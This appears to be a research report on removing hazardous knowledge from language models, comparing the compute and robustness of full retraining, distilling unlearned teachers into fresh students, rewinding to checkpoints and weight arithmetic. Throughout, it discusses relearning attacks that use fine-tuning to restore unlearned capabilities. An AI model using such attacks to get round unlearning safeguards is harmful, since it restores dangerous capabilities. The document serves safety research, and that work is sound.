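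Fully retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take $6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money by assuming that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that an hour on an Nvidia H800 costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions, the run would cost between $14 million and $67 million. It would take about 56 days on 10,000 chips at 25% of peak speed.

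The estimate is rough. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the $2N$ rule because it omits the compute used by attention, which is significant in small models that process long texts. The paper's correction shrinks as models grow. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ should include only the parameters used for that token.

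### Distillation

The student trains on every token, at $6N_{\text{student}}$, and the teacher has to run on the same token to supply the target, at $2N_{\text{teacher}}$:

$$C = (6N_{\text{student}} + 2N_{\text{teacher}}) \times D_{\text{distil}}$$

Busbridge and colleagues' version has a further term for training the teacher. It drops out here because the developer already owns one. Dividing by $6ND$ gives the compute share, where $s$ is the student's size relative to the original model and $t$ is the fraction of the original tokens it trains on:

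$$\text{compute share} = \left(s + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) t$$

Distilling into a fresh student of the same size on all 20 trillion tokens takes $8ND$ of compute, or 133% of full retraining. It saves compute only if it stops before 75% of the tokens. Stopping at 30% of the tokens takes 40% of the compute of full retraining.

Distilling a quarter-size student on all the tokens takes 58% of the compute used to train the original model, and more than half of that goes to running the teacher. Training a quarter-size model directly on filtered data would take 25%. So if the developer has a good filter, distillation saves compute only when the student needs many fewer tokens than ordinary training would.

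Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that when a teacher is already available, distillation works better than ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training is better. They also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Their teachers had not been through unlearning, but the result suggests that if unlearning worsens a teacher's predictions on ordinary text, the student's predictions will be worse too.

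Lee and colleagues report matching a filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute, but they measure compute in training steps, which leaves out the teacher's forward passes. If the steps are of equal size, the formula gives 80% to 107% once those passes are included.

### Storing the teacher's outputs

A developer can run the teacher once, save its outputs and train several students on them. This saves nothing on the first student, but each later one takes only $6N_{\text{student}}$ FLOPs per token, so four students the same size as the teacher would average $6.5ND$ each. The saving disappears if the developer changes the unlearned teacher between attempts, because the stored outputs are then out of date.

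The difficulty is storing the teacher's output. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) gives sizes for a teacher with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The teacher's full output takes 303,872 bytes per position, or about 6 million terabytes over 20 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 256 most likely tokens at each position takes 1,536 bytes, or about 31,000 terabytes over the same 20 trillion tokens.

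*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that truncation of this kind gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. The bias would be extreme for a teacher that has unlearned by entropy maximisation, because its predictions on hazardous text are almost flat and the top 256 tokens would hold only about 0.2% of the probability. Anshumann and colleagues instead store a random sample of tokens, drawn so that the student's training signal is correct on average. With the outputs already stored, training students of 300 million to 3 billion parameters took less than 10% longer than ordinary training.

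Another solution is to store the teacher's last internal vector, from which its final layer computes all the probabilities. This takes 8,192 bytes per position for the same teacher, or about 164,000 terabytes in the example, and loses only rounding precision. Rebuilding the probabilities takes about 1.2 billion operations per token, compared with 200 billion for a full forward pass through a 100-billion-parameter model. A teacher of that size would probably have a longer vector, which would increase both the storage and the operations needed to rebuild the probabilities.

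Developers can also reduce compute by distilling on less text. In *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026) cut total training time by 70% by selecting the texts on which the student's predictions were least certain. But their students were already trained models, and the runs covered only 80 million tokens. The reduction may not carry over to a student trained from scratch, because all of its predictions are uncertain at first.

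### Rewinding, continued pretraining and unlearning

Rewinding to a checkpoint at fraction $f$ of training means repeating the remaining $1 - f$ of the tokens, which takes $(1-f) \times 6ND$ FLOPs. Unlike distillation, it doesn't require running a teacher. Continued pretraining takes $6N$ FLOPs per added token.

| Option | Formula | Operations | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | $6ND$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 100% |
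| Same-size distillation, all tokens | $8ND$ | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 133% |
| Same-size distillation, 30% of tokens | $8N \times 0.3D$ | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 40% |
| Quarter-size distillation, all tokens | $3.5ND$ | $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 58% |
| Rewinding to 90% | $0.1 \times 6ND$ | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 10% |
| Continued pretraining, 273 million tokens | $6N \times 2.73 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.0014% |

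Unlearning is also a short training run. If it covers 2 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the original data, it uses about 0.01% of the compute of full retraining. Methods that also run a frozen copy of the model, such as RMU, use slightly more.

These formulas give the compute for a chosen number of tokens, but not the number of tokens a remedy needs. When Lee and colleagues applied distillation to Gemma 2 2B, a released Google model, they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The model lost almost five points on MMLU, and they suspect it needed more training.

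### Repeating what comes after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't follow instructions reliably. The developer then usually runs mid-training, instruction tuning on example conversations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Changing the base model changes the starting point for all these stages, so the developer has to run them again.

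Mid-training compute is the easiest to estimate, because it takes $6N$ FLOPs per token, like the rest of pretraining. Mid-training used about 9% of the training tokens for O'Brien and colleagues' models. In a run with those proportions, rewinding to the 90% point restarts training almost exactly where mid-training begins, so the retrained 10% already includes it. A student distilled only on general web text would need additional compute for mid-training.

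The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides it into generating answers, updating the model and grading. By the standard estimate, each generated token takes about $2N$ operations to produce and $6N$ to learn from, plus whatever the grader uses. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does, so each operation costs more money.

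Two years ago, post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) took so little compute that a developer could have ignored it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2% of the total. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining.

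Some developers have put a much larger share of compute into post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model whose post-training took more compute than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of that later model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor is an extreme case because it specialises other companies' base models for one kind of work, but the share may well keep rising at other developers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew, though in a model of only 20 million parameters.

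Suppose post-training costs a fraction $p$ of pretraining, and a remedy has compute share $r$ before post-training. Redoing everything costs $1 + p$, so the remedy's true share is

$$\frac{r + p}{1 + p}$$

| Remedy applied to the base model | Without post-training | $p = 10\%$ | $p = 100\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-size distillation, all tokens | 133% | 130% | 117% |
| Same-size distillation, 30% of tokens | 40% | 45% | 70% |
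| Rewinding to 90% | 10% | 18% | 55% |
| Continued pretraining, 273 million tokens | 0.0014% | 9% | 50% |

If post-training takes 85% of total compute, as at Cursor, even the option in the last row would take 85% of the compute needed to redo everything. As post-training's share grows, the choice of remedy for the base model makes less difference to the total, and full retraining looks less excessive by comparison.

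A developer can get around this by unlearning the hazard in the finished model and then distilling that model, so that the student also picks up at least some of its conversational behaviour.

Another approach is to reuse training data from the first post-training. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models by reinforcement learning in fields such as mathematics and programming, then has them write training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that models trained on this data perform only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closes the gap. A developer who had kept such data could probably check it for hazardous material, then use it to restore most of the performance that a repaired base model would otherwise have to regain through new post-training. DeepSeek did not test this as part of a remedy.

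Unlearning the base model and then repeating post-training takes little compute, but the post-training may restore the hazardous knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to lower a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the score rose to 78.3%. The order of the steps therefore affects safety as well as compute.

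### Labels, tests, time and failed attempts

The options differ in how much labelled text they need. In the example, full retraining requires running a filter over 20 trillion tokens, while rewinding to 90% requires filtering only the last 2 trillion. Filtering takes a small share of the training compute, and with the filter O'Brien and colleagues used, that share would be even smaller for a larger model. Labelling the text accurately is harder, but distillation largely avoids this. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of their pretraining data for the unlearning step and distilled on unlabelled text.

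Testing the repaired model also takes little compute. An attack of 300 million tokens, the length of O'Brien and colleagues' longest, would take $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations on the example model. Repeating it at ten learning rates would take 0.015% of the compute needed for full retraining. The developer also has to rerun its ordinary safety and capability tests, some of which need human experts.

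Time may matter more to a company than money. On 10,000 chips, full retraining would take 56 days, same-size distillation on 30% of the tokens about 22 days, and rewinding to 90% of training just under 6 days. Post-training and testing come after that, and the chips can't train the next model in the meantime. A two-month delay would matter to a company under pressure to release a model. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's partly because market pressure left OpenAI too little time to scale up post-training.

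A remedy may not work the first time. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. Much of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. Full retraining needs little new experimentation because it mostly repeats a recipe that the developer knows works. Distilling an unlearned model is new at this scale, and the developer would have to choose an unlearning method, a number of tokens and perhaps an amount of noise. If each attempt uses 40% of the compute of full retraining, two failures and a success use 120%.

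### When distillation is nearly free

The remedy adds far less compute if the developer was going to distil anyway. Suppose it already plans to make a quarter-size version of the example model. It would then carry out the $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for distillation and the post-training of the small model regardless, so the remedy adds only the unlearning of the teacher beforehand. At 2 billion tokens, unlearning takes $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 0.02% of the planned distillation. Lee and colleagues also describe the additional compute as minimal.

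The saving applies only if the student starts from random weights and learns from the unlearned teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. Some developers instead start from a pruned copy of the teacher, which may retain the latent capability. The specialist distillation in *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't meet these conditions because it trains an existing base model on text that the specialists wrote.

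Distilling into a smaller model also leaves the large original unchanged. That suits a developer who wants to publish the small model's weights and keep the large model behind a monitored interface. If the large model needs the remedy too, the developer has to train a student of the same size, which takes more compute.

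## Proofs and experiments on rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

The compute needed for a rewind is easy to calculate, since restarting at 90% of training repeats the last 10%. Its effect is harder to predict, because the model may already have learned most of the hazardous material by that checkpoint. Researchers have proved that rewinding can remove the influence of chosen data, but under conditions that language-model training doesn't meet. Few experiments exist, and none appears to measure how well a rewound language model resists relearning.

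### Sharded training

The idea of going back to a saved state comes from privacy research on deleting people's records from trained models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed organising training in advance so that this takes little retraining. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer splits the data at random into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each. The models share no information.
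2. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in $R$ slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. When the system is in use, every model answers and the majority wins.
4. To delete a record, the developer finds the one model that trained on it, goes back to the checkpoint before the record's slice, and retrains from there without the record.

The removal is exact because neither the checkpoint nor the other models were trained on the record. The resulting system has the same probability distribution as one trained without the record from the start.

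With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, the best-case speed-up over full retraining for a single deletion is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 times for 20 shards and 50 slices. The speed-up shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With those settings, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had learned from a twentieth of the data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

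Sharding saves time only when the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. A subject like virology fills thousands of documents. If 60 documents are spread at random among 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is $(1 - 1/20)^{60}$, or about 5%, so on average 19 of the 20 models need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data most likely to need deletion, but a developer who could identify the hazardous documents beforehand could leave them out of training. Twenty language models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably also be much worse than one model trained on all of it.

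### Rewind-to-Delete

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, rewind a single model that has had ordinary training. If the original training takes $T$ steps, the procedure is:

1. Train the model by gradient descent and save the checkpoint $\theta_{T-K}$, from $K$ steps before the end.
2. Add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the final weights before using the model.
3. When a deletion request arrives, load the checkpoint and train for $K$ steps on the retained data only.
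4. Add Gaussian noise of the same size to the result.

A developer who didn't save the checkpoint can reconstruct it by running training backwards. With $f_D$ for the loss on the original data and $\eta$ for the step size, each earlier set of weights is the solution of

$$\theta_{t-1} = \arg\min_x \Big\{ -f_D(x) + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|x - \theta_t\|^2 \Big\}$$

This has a single solution if the step size is small enough.

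Unlike a SISA checkpoint, this procedure's checkpoint was already trained on the data to be deleted, because full-batch gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step. The $K$ new steps weaken the deleted data's influence, and the noise hides what is left.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. Let $X$ be the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the weights after training on the retained data alone, both with noise. For every set $A$ of possible weights,

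$$P[X \in A] \leq e^{\epsilon} P[Y \in A] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. This would also cover relearning attacks. An attacker who fine-tunes the unlearned weights would succeed about as often as one who fine-tunes the retrained weights, which is the ideal for any remedy.

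Exact retraining doesn't always protect deleted text from an attacker who also has the original model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) recovered deleted text after exact retraining by using the original model to guide the retrained one. This hardly matters for a hazardous capability, since anyone who holds the original model already has the capability. But it means that a developer who keeps checkpoints for rewinding has to guard them as closely as the original.

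The size of the noise, its standard deviation $\sigma$, is

$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\epsilon}, \qquad h(K) = \Big[\Big(1 + \tfrac{\eta L n}{n-m}\Big)^{T-K} - 1\Big](1+\eta L)^K$$

The developer deletes $m$ of $n$ examples. $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient from any example, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. When $K = T$, the procedure is full retraining, so $h(K)$ is zero and no noise is needed.

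The proof assumes that both limits exist, that the step size is constant and small, and that every step uses the full dataset. Developers of language models train on small batches, usually with more elaborate optimisers and a changing learning rate. For the example model in the cost calculations, a single step on the full dataset of 20 trillion tokens would take as much compute as the entire original training. Even for an image classifier with 11 million parameters, Mu and Klabjan used batches of 512 because full-batch training was too demanding. Their experiments therefore don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

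The noise is a bigger problem. When the deleted share is tiny, $h(K)$ is close to $(1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K$. Suppose $\eta L$ is 0.002, about the value for the smaller of the two networks in the experiments, and training takes 10,000 steps. Then $h(0)$ is about 480 million, and noise on that scale would wipe out everything the model had learned. Rewinding halfway would reduce the noise by less than 1%. To halve it, the developer would have to go back to about step 350 and repeat more than 96% of the training.

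These figures describe the worst case. On a nonconvex loss, a small difference between two training runs can grow at every step, and the formula assumes the largest possible growth. Real runs may stay much closer together, so a short rewind might work well even where the proof gives no useful guarantee.

Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the proof to training on random batches. They compare two runs that draw the same batches wherever possible, and they bound the average distance between the runs. Because the bound applies only to the average, the noise needed for a given distance is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, or 100 when $\delta$ is 0.0001. They also analyse continuing from the final model on the retained data, the counterpart of continued pretraining. Their proof for this method requires the loss to be strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere like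 a bowl. Their proof for rewinding also covers nonconvex losses, which neural networks have. A finished model can be stuck at a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids this.

The experiments on rewinding itself used small classifiers. In one, Mu and Klabjan trained an image classifier to label celebrities' faces as male or female, then deleted about 2% of the data by removing some of the celebrities. They tested the result with a membership inference attack, which tries to distinguish deleted images from images never used in training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack scored 0.85 after continued training on the retained images, 0.77 after repeating 7% to 10% of training, and 0.68 after repeating 36% to 37%. But it scored 0.72 after repeating 74%, and 0.81 on a model retrained from scratch without noise, which had never been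 trained on the deleted images. The attack was evidently detecting other differences between the two groups of faces, and noise in the rewound models' weights probably lowered their scores. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much information rewinding removed.

### Replaying a recorded run

*Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) avoids noise by making the replay exact. During the original training, the developer logs the order of the documents, the random seeds and the learning rate. To delete documents, the developer loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them appeared and repeats the logged run, replacing each deleted document with blank text that contributes nothing to the loss. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, because two models with the same weights but different optimiser states will diverge as soon as training continues.

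X tested this on extra training runs for language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In every case the replayed model matched, bit for bit, the model from a separate run with the same documents blanked out. Each run used a single chip and a fixed software setup, and exact repetition would be much harder across thousands of chips. Developers also can't apply the method to a model unless they logged its training in this way. X did not remove hazardous knowledge or try to restore what the replay had deleted.

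The saving depended on where the deleted documents fell in the training order. The replay covered 41% of the run when they made up 1% of the data and all came late, but it started from the beginning when they made up a random 5%. Replaying from the beginning took 3,136 seconds for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

### Where the hazardous text falls

Pretraining usually uses each document once or a few times, so a checkpoint contains nothing from documents that appear only later. If the hazardous documents are spread evenly through training, a checkpoint at fraction $f$ has already been trained on a fraction $f$ of them. Suppose the example model's 20 trillion tokens include 2 billion tokens of hazardous text. Rewinding to 90% avoids 200 million of those tokens, but the checkpoint has still been trained on the other 1.8 billion. That is six times as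 much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest relearning attack.

To avoid all the hazardous data, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the first hazardous document. If $m$ such documents are placed at random in the training run, they divide it into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length. The first document comes, on average, after $1/(m+1)$ of the run, so the developer has to repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of it. X calculates this share as 50% for one document, 95.2% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. For a subject with thousands of documents, rewinding is practically the same as full retraining.

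Rewinding looks much better if the hazardous text is concentrated near the end of training. The specialist data in mid-training could well include technical papers on dangerous subjects. The last column of this table assumes that 80% of the hazardous text is spread evenly over the last tenth of training and the other 20% evenly over the earlier part.

| Restart point | Compute share | Hazardous text avoided, even spread | Hazardous text avoided, 80% in last tenth |
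|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the concentrated case, the obvious place to restart is the beginning of mid-training, at the 90% point. Restarting from the halfway point takes five times the compute and avoids only another 9% of the hazardous text. But by the 90% point the model has already seen 20% of the hazardous text, which would be 400 million tokens in the example and could be enough to teach it a good deal.

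O'Brien and colleagues' data was close to the even case. Their keyword filter flagged similar shares of documents in pretraining and mid-training, so rewinding to the start of mid-training would have avoided only about a tenth of the flagged text. Many flagged documents were harmless, though, and the dangerous ones may have been distributed differently.

The share of text avoided probably overstates the share of capability removed, because a model usually learns less from its thousandth document on a subject than from its first. Any further loss would have to come from the model forgetting as it retrains on filtered data.

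### Testing saved checkpoints

A developer can learn which case applies by testing the checkpoints it already has. If scores on hazardous questions rise gradually through pretraining, a short rewind will remove little of the capability. If they stay low until mid-training and then jump, rewinding to the start of mid-training is promising. The test takes little compute because the model only has to answer questions.

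A model may score low at an early checkpoint even if it knows the answers, because it may not learn to handle multiple-choice questions until mid-training. The developer can check this by also testing a harmless subject of similar difficulty. If scores on the hazardous and harmless subjects jump together, the model has probably become better at answering questions in general.

Relearning attacks on the checkpoints would give better evidence of latent capability. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that would suit the purpose:

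$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{k} \big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, $\Phi$ is the error on the removed material, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on it. If a checkpoint already holds the material, its error falls quickly, so its total is small. Tran and Woo used this measure on image models after unlearning. For the example language model, attacking ten checkpoints with 300 million tokens each, at ten learning rates, would take 0.15% of the compute for full retraining. Early checkpoints may learn every subject more slowly, so the test also needs a harmless subject for comparison.

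The developer should test a series of checkpoints, because abilities can disappear during training. For *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it used "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she". By step 925 it was right on 94% of the test items. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none, although the training data had not changed and the loss did not reflect the reversal. The model had replaced the rule with a simpler pattern, that "he" is more common than "she" in the text overall. The same rise and fall appeared in the smaller models of Pythia, a public series with saved checkpoints, but no longer at 410 million parameters.

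If a hazardous ability behaved this way, rewinding could land on a checkpoint where it was stronger than in the finished model. Other results from Li and Sreedhar count against relying on an ability to fade by itself once its supporting text is gone. They edited a collection of children's stories in which the rule normally survives. Replacing every "she" that followed a girl's name destroyed the rule in all three runs, but replacing 44% of them, the edit closest to merely withholding the evidence, destroyed it in none. Filtering data also withholds evidence for a hazardous capability without contradicting it, though a grammatical rule in a tiny model is a distant comparison for knowledge of virology.

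### Subtracting what a checkpoint learns

Instead of training forward from a checkpoint, a developer can use one to estimate what the unwanted data did to the final model. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call this model state arithmetic. They start with a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tune it on that set to get $\theta_1$. The difference, $\theta_1 - \theta_0$, is the forget vector $\vec\theta_f$. Further fine-tuning on a sample of the retain set gives $\theta_2$ and a retain vector, $\vec\theta_r = \theta_2 - \theta_0$. They then change the final weights $\theta_D$ directly:

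$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,\vec\theta_f + \beta\,\vec\theta_r$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each change. The compute required grows with the size of the forget set, regardless of how far back the checkpoint is, so this method takes far less compute than a real rewind. Rezaei and colleagues take the vector from an early checkpoint because they suppose that a model that already knows the material shows less clearly what learning it changes.

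They tested the method on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, and on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first received extra training on the material to remove, from one of three benchmarks:

- TOFU has facts about 200 invented authors, and the main task is to remove a tenth of them.
- RESTOR has false statements about well-known people and things. Removing them should bring back the model's original, correct answers.
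- MUSE-Books has 29 books, and the task is to remove four.

The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 500 billion tokens to the end of pretraining, at about 4 trillion. The table gives accuracy on RESTOR, how often the model's TOFU answers matched those of a model never trained on the removed authors, and how much knowledge of the other authors and books the model retained.

| Checkpoint | RESTOR accuracy | TOFU, matches clean model | TOFU, other authors | MUSE-Books, other books |
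|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | 45.7% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2,207 billion | 46.2% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 3,691 billion | 47.3% | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 3,859 billion | 47.6% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Just before the extra training | 47.8% | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The false statements had lowered RESTOR accuracy from 49.8% to 37.6%. The latest checkpoint recovered 84% of that loss, and the earliest recovered 66%. The checkpoint's age mattered more on the other benchmarks, where the earliest one did much more damage to what the model should have kept. A checkpoint a few hundred billion tokens back worked about as well as the latest one. RMU hid the removed TOFU authors slightly better and kept more about the others, but its answers matched the clean model's only 8% of the time.

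For hazardous knowledge, the method has the same weakness as rewinding, since it needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the material. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Rezaei and colleagues found that a checkpoint from after the exposure did worse than clean ones on several measures. Their models also saw the forget sets during fine-tuning or a late stage of training, and Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. The main experiments by Rezaei and colleagues measure answers, memorised text and membership inference, but do not include a relearning attack. The final weights stay close to the original model's, so there is no reason yet to assume the resulting model would resist such an attack.

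### When safety training begins

A developer who rewinds can change the rest of training in other ways, for example by adding text that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether such text has to be added early. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers, along with examples of refusals. In some versions they also marked harmful passages with a special tag. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

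With ordinary sampling, the models that began the interventions 20% or 60% of the way through training complied least often with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied most often. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning worked better when the system used the tags to discard risky continuations while generating text. Average scores on general benchmarks varied little, from 35.6% to 37.2%. Timing was confounded with the amount of safety data, because models that started earlier saw more of it, although more data did not consistently make a model safer.

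These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to change how a model behaves and can rewind to 60% or even 20%. They are weaker evidence about removing knowledge, because the models had seen only safe text before the interventions began, while a rewound model would already have learned from the hazardous material. Sam and colleagues also measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a poor guide to latent capability.

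### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have rewound a language model to remove hazardous knowledge and then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. It is therefore unknown how much robustness rewinding recovers, whatever share of compute it uses.

A researcher could run a first test without a frontier model, using a setup like O'Brien and colleagues'. They would take the unfiltered model's checkpoint from just before mid-training and repeat only the last 50 billion tokens, on filtered data, for about 9% of the original compute. Running the same relearning attack on this model, an unlearned model and a fully filtered model would give one measurement of how much robustness rewinding recovers. Repeating the test from earlier checkpoints would show how quickly that amount rises with compute. The researcher would also need a second set of models with the hazardous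 text moved into mid-training, because a test on models that saw this text evenly throughout training could understate how well rewinding would work for a developer whose hazardous text arrived late.

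## Controlled experiments on distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student

A fresh student starts from random weights, so it can acquire the hazardous capability only through the teacher's outputs, whereas a rewound model starts from a checkpoint that has usually learned much of the hazardous material already. Lee and colleagues ran the main experiments on how much of the capability reaches the student. They trained small models from scratch, so they could also train a model on perfectly filtered data for each comparison. Their students were harder to retrain in the capability than the unlearned teachers, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as the model trained on filtered data. How well distillation works depends on how thoroughly the teacher has unlearned the capability and on how much its predictions on harmless text still reveal.

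### Korean and multiplication as stand-ins for a hazard

The first test bed is a model with 100 million parameters, a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2. It trained on about 2 billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. The goal is to remove its Korean ability while keeping its English. The filtered model has the same design but trained on about 1 billion tokens of English alone.

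The second test bed is a model with 300 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of English mixed with arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of equations and short word problems about marbles or cookies. The aim is to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, so the filtered model trained on data without multiplication or division. In both test beds, the filtered model saw roughly as much of the retained subject as the original model did.

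Korean and English are easy to tell apart, and a model can predict English text without knowing any Korean. Multiplication and addition are much harder to separate, because their word problems share a style and depend on the same knowledge of numbers. Virology and the rest of biology probably resemble the arithmetic case more than the language case.

The relearning attack is the 500-step one described earlier. It uses 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. The arithmetic attack mixes in some English and brings even the filtered model, which had never been trained on multiplication or division, to about 50%.

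### Matching a filtered model's outputs

Before testing any unlearning method, Lee and colleagues tested the best result that such a method could achieve. They trained two students, the original model and a fresh model, to reproduce the filtered model's probabilities on the full pretraining data, including the Korean. Both students produced almost the same outputs as the filtered model. Under attack, the student that started as the original model regained the removed capability much faster than either the filtered model or the fresh student.

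The fresh student had the same teacher, text and loss as the other student but relearned slowly, so the difference must come from the starting weights. Without the fresh student, the result would have at least two other explanations. Distillation might make any model quick to relearn, or the teacher's probabilities might contain information about Korean.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how two models can behave alike but learn at different speeds. The model's skill at the unwanted task is $f = ab$. An attacker raises $f$ by gradient steps of size $\eta$, each of which adds $\eta b$ to $a$ and $\eta a$ to $b$. A model that learned the task and then suppressed it might have $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, while a model that never learned it might have $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both have zero skill. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step raises the skill to 0.25 in the suppressed model and to 0.0001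 in the other. Suppression only had to change $a$, so the large $b$ from the original training remains and makes the attacker's first step more effective.

Gradient difference and entropy maximisation both score a model by its outputs. At best, they could make those outputs match a filtered model's, and the experiment shows that a model whose outputs match can still be easy to retrain. Better losses of this kind therefore won't make unlearning robust by themselves.

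### Unlearning first and then distilling

A developer who had a filtered model to use as a teacher would not need a remedy. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned model. They call the method Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Run an ordinary unlearning method on the original model, using a small labelled sample.
2. Create a student with the same design and random weights.
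3. Train the student to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the original pretraining data, without labelling or filtering it.

Step 3 includes the Korean text, but entropy maximisation has made the teacher's predictions on it almost uniform, so they contain almost no information about Korean.

Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU on both test beds, then attacked each unlearned model, its student and the filtered model. The students were consistently more robust to relearning than their teachers, and in some cases almost as robust as the filtered model.

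The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the student relearned quickly. Its teacher had been a poor one, as these accuracies show.

| Arithmetic model | Addition and subtraction (keep) | Multiplication and division (remove) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After entropy maximisation | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

RMU removed less of the unwanted skill and did more damage to the wanted one. It also did poorly on language. At the lowest of eight learning rates, it raised the Korean loss only to 7.3, far below the roughly 12.5 expected from a model that assigns equal probability to every token, and English had already become slightly worse. At the highest rate, the Korean loss reached 11.3, but the English loss doubled from 4.9 to 9.9. Entropy maximisation raised the Korean loss almost to the equal-probability level and left the English loss at 5.0.

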